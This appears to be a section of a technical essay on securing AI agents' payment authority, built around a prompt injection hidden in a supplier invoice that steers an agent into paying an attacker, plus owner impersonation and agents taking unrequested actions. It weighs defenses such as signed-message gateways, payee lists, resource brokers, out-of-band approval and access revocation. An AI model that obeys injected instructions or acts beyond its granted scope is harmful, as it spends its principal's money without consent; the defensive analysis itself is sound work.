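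David C also cites a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes someone's content, its privileges should drop to that person's. If the rule were applied strictly, Alice's agent would lose its payment permission as soon as it opened the invoice, because Birch Paper can't make payments from Acme's account. That would stop the attack, but it would also prevent the agent from paying any invoice it had read.

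The agent can also misuse Alice's authority by mistake. If it confuses Birch Paper with another supplier called Birch Packaging, the payment system receives a valid token and a payment request within the limits, just as it does in the attack.

Coding agents make comparable mistakes. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers, one of which measured how often agents take actions that nobody requested. That paper used 500 harmless scenarios and about 7,500 runs. Removing the sentence in the prompt that stated what the agent was authorized to do raised Claude Code's rate from 0.0% to 17.1%. The agent may already have had permission for these actions, so a permission check wouldn't necessarily have stopped them. None of the access-control papers in the review addresses this problem.

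### What the token still guarantees

A valid token still limits what a manipulated or mistaken agent can do, provided that the payment system enforces its claims and both parties' limits. With the five-minute sample token that names Alice and her agent:

- The agent can use the token only at the payment system.
- It can create payments but can't, for example, read contracts.
- No single payment can exceed $200.
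- The token stops working after five minutes.

These limits hold whatever the invoice contains and however the model interprets it. Together they put an upper bound on the damage, but the bound may be much higher than $200:

**largest loss = largest single payment × number of payments the system accepts**

At ten requests a second, the agent could make 3,000 payments totaling $600,000 in five minutes, then get another token. A daily maximum of $1,000 would cap the loss, but the payment system would have to keep the running total because neither the token's scope nor its expiry time limits total spending. Surapani and colleagues consider limits on the combined effect of many calls to be one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorization.

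### Checking who asked and what the call contains

To prevent losses below that bound, a company has to examine individual calls. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, describes a gateway that does this on a separate machine, where the agent can't read or change the rules. It ties each call to a person as follows:

1. Alice's software signs every message she sends to the agent, using a secret key that it shares with the gateway. The signature covers her user ID, the session, the message text, the time and a random value that works only once.
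2. The gateway verifies the signature. It rejects a message whose timestamp is more than five minutes off or whose random value it has seen before.
3. The first accepted message ties the session to Alice, and the gateway rejects messages from anyone else in that session.
4. When the agent calls a tool, it has to include the ID of her latest accepted message, which is valid only for a limited time.
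5. The gateway looks up Alice's role and decides whether to allow the call.

The policy specifies which roles may use each tool. It can also restrict a call's arguments, such as file paths, web addresses and recipients, and limit how often the agent may use a tool. If Ben claims in a message that Alice has approved a payment, he doesn't gain her role, because the gateway relies on signatures rather than the message text.

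Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attacks adapted from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead live agents. Each model faced each attack five times and failed that attack if it attempted the dangerous call even once. Claude Fable 5 refused all eight attacks. Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive model in the test, refused four, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash refused three each.

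With the gateway in place, no dangerous call reached a tool. The setup almost guaranteed this result, because the gateway treated the caller as someone other than the owner and reserved the dangerous tools for owners. Kodathala acknowledges this but stresses that the outcome was the same for every model. A content-safety classifier flagged only four of the same eight prompts, because attacks such as "Send $200 to this account" read like ordinary requests and contain nothing offensive or dangerous.

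A second comparison gives a better idea of what each part of the gateway contributes. It used nine cases from the same study:

| Checks in place | Cases blocked |
|---|---|
| Signed messages, roles and rules about arguments | 9 of 9 |
| Rules about arguments only | 4 of 9 |
| Delegation tokens only | 0 of 9 |

The rules about arguments missed five cases in which someone posed as the owner to use a tool the owner legitimately needs. The designers of delegation tokens expect companies to combine them with a separate policy, so the last row doesn't show that the tokens are useless. Kodathala also rebuilt the logic of the two simpler designs instead of running the original products.

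Signed messages don't help against the sentence in invoice 1042, because it reaches the agent during Alice's own session. Kodathala tested this kind of attack with two models on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The gateway blocked all seven calls that served the attacker, including payments and password changes. It did so by enforcing a list of known payees, and any other system that enforced the same list would have blocked them too. No attack fully succeeded without the gateway either, so the test is better evidence of the list's drawbacks than of its benefits. The list blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee, which reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80%.

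If Acme used such a list, it would have these effects on payments within the agent's limit:

| Payment that the agent requests | Does Alice want it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $200 to the attacker's account | No | Blocked |
| $100 to a new supplier | Yes | Blocked |
| $100 to Birch Packaging, a known supplier, by mistake | No | Allowed |
| $100 to Birch Paper for goods that never arrived | No | Allowed |
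| $100 to Birch Paper for an invoice that Acme has already paid | No | Allowed |

The last three payments go to permitted accounts for the wrong reasons. Acme could catch the duplicate by recording which invoices it has paid, and the missing goods by comparing invoices with delivery records. Each extra rule catches one kind of error, and somebody has to anticipate that error and maintain the rule.

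The gateway adds at most 0.03 milliseconds to a decision, so its main burden is administrative. Every user needs a key. The gateway wouldn't support a Slack thread that Alice and Ben steer together, because each session belongs to one person, and a scheduled task would need a system account to sign its messages. The gateway can also check only the calls that pass through it. When Kodathala left the built-in tools of two agent programs enabled, the model used those tools and never contacted the gateway.

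Another approach is to compare an agent's actions with its past behavior. Agent-Sentry, one of the systems Rashidi reviews, learns normal sequences of actions and flags departures from them. It stopped 94.3% of prompt injections that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed 95.1% of legitimate runs. At a company that pays 200 invoices a day, it would therefore interrupt about ten legitimate payments daily, and a wrong payment that looked routine could still get through.

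### Access that the agent gains while working

A permitted call can also give the agent powers that nobody considered when granting its permissions. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may spend $20 on one isolated server with read-only access. The price is within the limit and the token covers the purchase, but the server the provider delivers comes with an administrator's credential and can connect to outside networks.

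Anthropic's proxy avoids part of this problem by blocking many requests for new credentials at Google Cloud. An agent whose job is to set up servers or accounts needs a less absolute rule. Zhu and Wang propose a broker that handles each new resource in stages:

1. It keeps whatever the provider returns out of the agent's reach.
2. It finds out from the provider what the resource can actually do, without relying on the description in the order.
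3. It compares those powers with the task's limits, taking into account everything the agent has already acquired.
4. If the resource is acceptable, it gives the agent a reference to it and keeps the real credential.
5. For each later action, it prepares a permit that works once, and checks the permit again at the moment the action takes effect.

The third step can catch problems that a spending limit would miss. An agent might sign up for four free servers under different names when the task allows only one. Or it might get a refund for a credential, which restores its budget, but still be able to use it.

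In simulations, the system accepted all 20 legitimate sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a test with real software containers, both legitimate cases finished and none of the 16 unsafe cases caused an unauthorized start. The test cases were scripted and no language model chose the actions, so the results show only that the broker applies its rules correctly in those cases.

A complete simulated sequence took about two milliseconds, excluding network and storage delays. Getting the information the broker needs would be harder. Zhu and Wang searched 32 public documents, covering payment, commerce and agent protocols and one benchmark, for 39 such details. No document supplied them all, and 1,230 of the 1,248 entries (39 for each document) were unavailable. The broker therefore depends on providers that can report what a resource can actually do, and on a way to withhold the resource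 until the check is complete. Even then, a manipulated agent could use an approved server for a permitted but unwanted action.

### The gap between checking and acting

A correct check can be out of date by the time the action happens. Suppose a gateway confirms at 9:00 that Birch Paper is a known supplier, and the payment then waits in a queue. At 9:02 someone changes the account number in the supplier record. At 9:05 the payment system looks up the number and sends the money to the new account.

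Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Rashidi finds the same pattern in several areas that researchers usually study separately. An agent may keep a permission after finishing the subtask that required it. A web page may change after an agent decides to click but before it clicks. An MCP client may examine a tool's description when it first finds the tool and trust the tool from then on.

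A related flaw in Claude Code versions before 1.0.111 could let a project's code run before the user had accepted the dialog asking whether to trust that project.

One study in the review combined prompt rewriting, monitoring for changes, and merging the check and the action into one tool. Across 66 tasks, the combination reduced the share of runs with this flaw from 12% to 8%.

A more reliable remedy is for the payment system to confirm the account number in the same operation that sends the money. Zhu and Wang require this of their single-use permits and reject designs in which one program checks the permit and another acts on it later. This remedy may require changes to the service itself. A company can put a gateway in front of an outside bank, but it can't combine its own check and the bank's transfer into a single operation unless the bank supports that.

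Even a perfectly timed check depends on a correct rule. Rashidi points out that every enforcement system in the review assumes its policy is written correctly. One reviewed study examined 1,709 real lists of commands that agents were forbidden to run. Attackers could bypass between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists, depending on the method of attack.

### Asking Alice through a separate channel

Alice knows whether she wants a payment, so asking her can catch errors that no general rule covers. But the question has to reach her, and her answer has to reach the payment system, without the agent being able to alter either.

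Under the IETF draft by Kasselman and colleagues, a click in the agent's own window doesn't count as authorization. The agent's software controls that window, so it could describe one payment and request another, or report a click that never happened. The draft requires each confirmation to be tied to an authorization server's grant, which other systems can verify.

The draft suggests Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) for this purpose. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, define it as a login and consent procedure that can use two devices, one where the user works with the application and one where she approves the request. Curity's *Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) Flow* describes the version in which the application keeps asking for the result. For Alice, it would work like this:

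1. The agent's program sends a request directly to Acme's authorization server, without going through her browser.
2. The server immediately returns an ID for the request.
3. The server contacts Alice on her phone, where she logs in and approves or refuses.
4. The program uses the ID to ask whether she has answered. If she has approved, it receives an access token.
5. The program presents that token to the payment system.

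The agent can't approve the request itself unless it also controls Alice's phone, but it may still influence what she reads there. A CIBA request can include a short explanation for the user, and ConnectID (2026) requires one when an application asks for identity details. The application supplies this text, so a manipulated agent could write "Pay Birch Paper $100" while requesting broader access. Acme's server could avoid this by writing the explanation itself from the amount and account number in the request, and by limiting the resulting token to those values.

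CIBA also fits poorly in the middle of a task because, as Kasselman and colleagues point out, only the client can start the procedure. Suppose the payment system detects, while processing a call, that the account is new. It can't use CIBA to ask Alice, so it would have to refuse the call and rely on the agent to request approval and try again.

Asking Alice to approve the payment also delays it and adds to consent fatigue, and a task that runs at night may have to wait until morning. If the forged invoice looks convincing, Alice may believe that Birch Paper has changed banks and approve the payment herself. The authorization server would then have valid proof that she consented, even though the payment was fraudulent.

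### Withdrawing access partway through

If someone notices a problem while the agent is working, Acme doesn't have to wait for the token to expire. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets systems send each other security alerts. The IETF draft mentions two sets of alerts that use it, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) and Risk Incident Sharing and Coordination (RISC). A system might send an alert when an administrator disables an account, a session ends, or someone may be reusing a token.

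The payment system could subscribe to alerts from Acme's login server. When an alert arrived, the payment system might end the session, reduce the agent's permissions, or evaluate the policy again before accepting another call. Kasselman and colleagues require it to act without undue delay and to stop relying on any earlier decision that the alert invalidates. If the token and the alert both name the agent, the payment system can block the agent and let Alice continue working.

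This makes signed tokens somewhat less simple to use. A service can normally check a token without contacting another system, but now it also has to receive alerts, store them and match them to the right tokens. The sender and receiver both have to support the framework, so an alert from Acme has no effect at an outside service that doesn't subscribe.

Something also has to trigger the alert, and David C recommends watching for failed tool calls because attackers usually need several attempts to refine an attack. If the hidden instruction first asked for $300, the payment system would reject the request, and Acme could then block the agent before it tried $200. But if the instruction asked for $200 the first time, no call would fail, so this alert would not be triggered.

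An alert that arrives after the transfer can help prevent the next payment, but it can't recover the money already sent. Acme could hold the first payment to any new account for a day, which would give its staff and Birch Paper time to notice the change. Genuine new suppliers would wait a day longer for their first payment.
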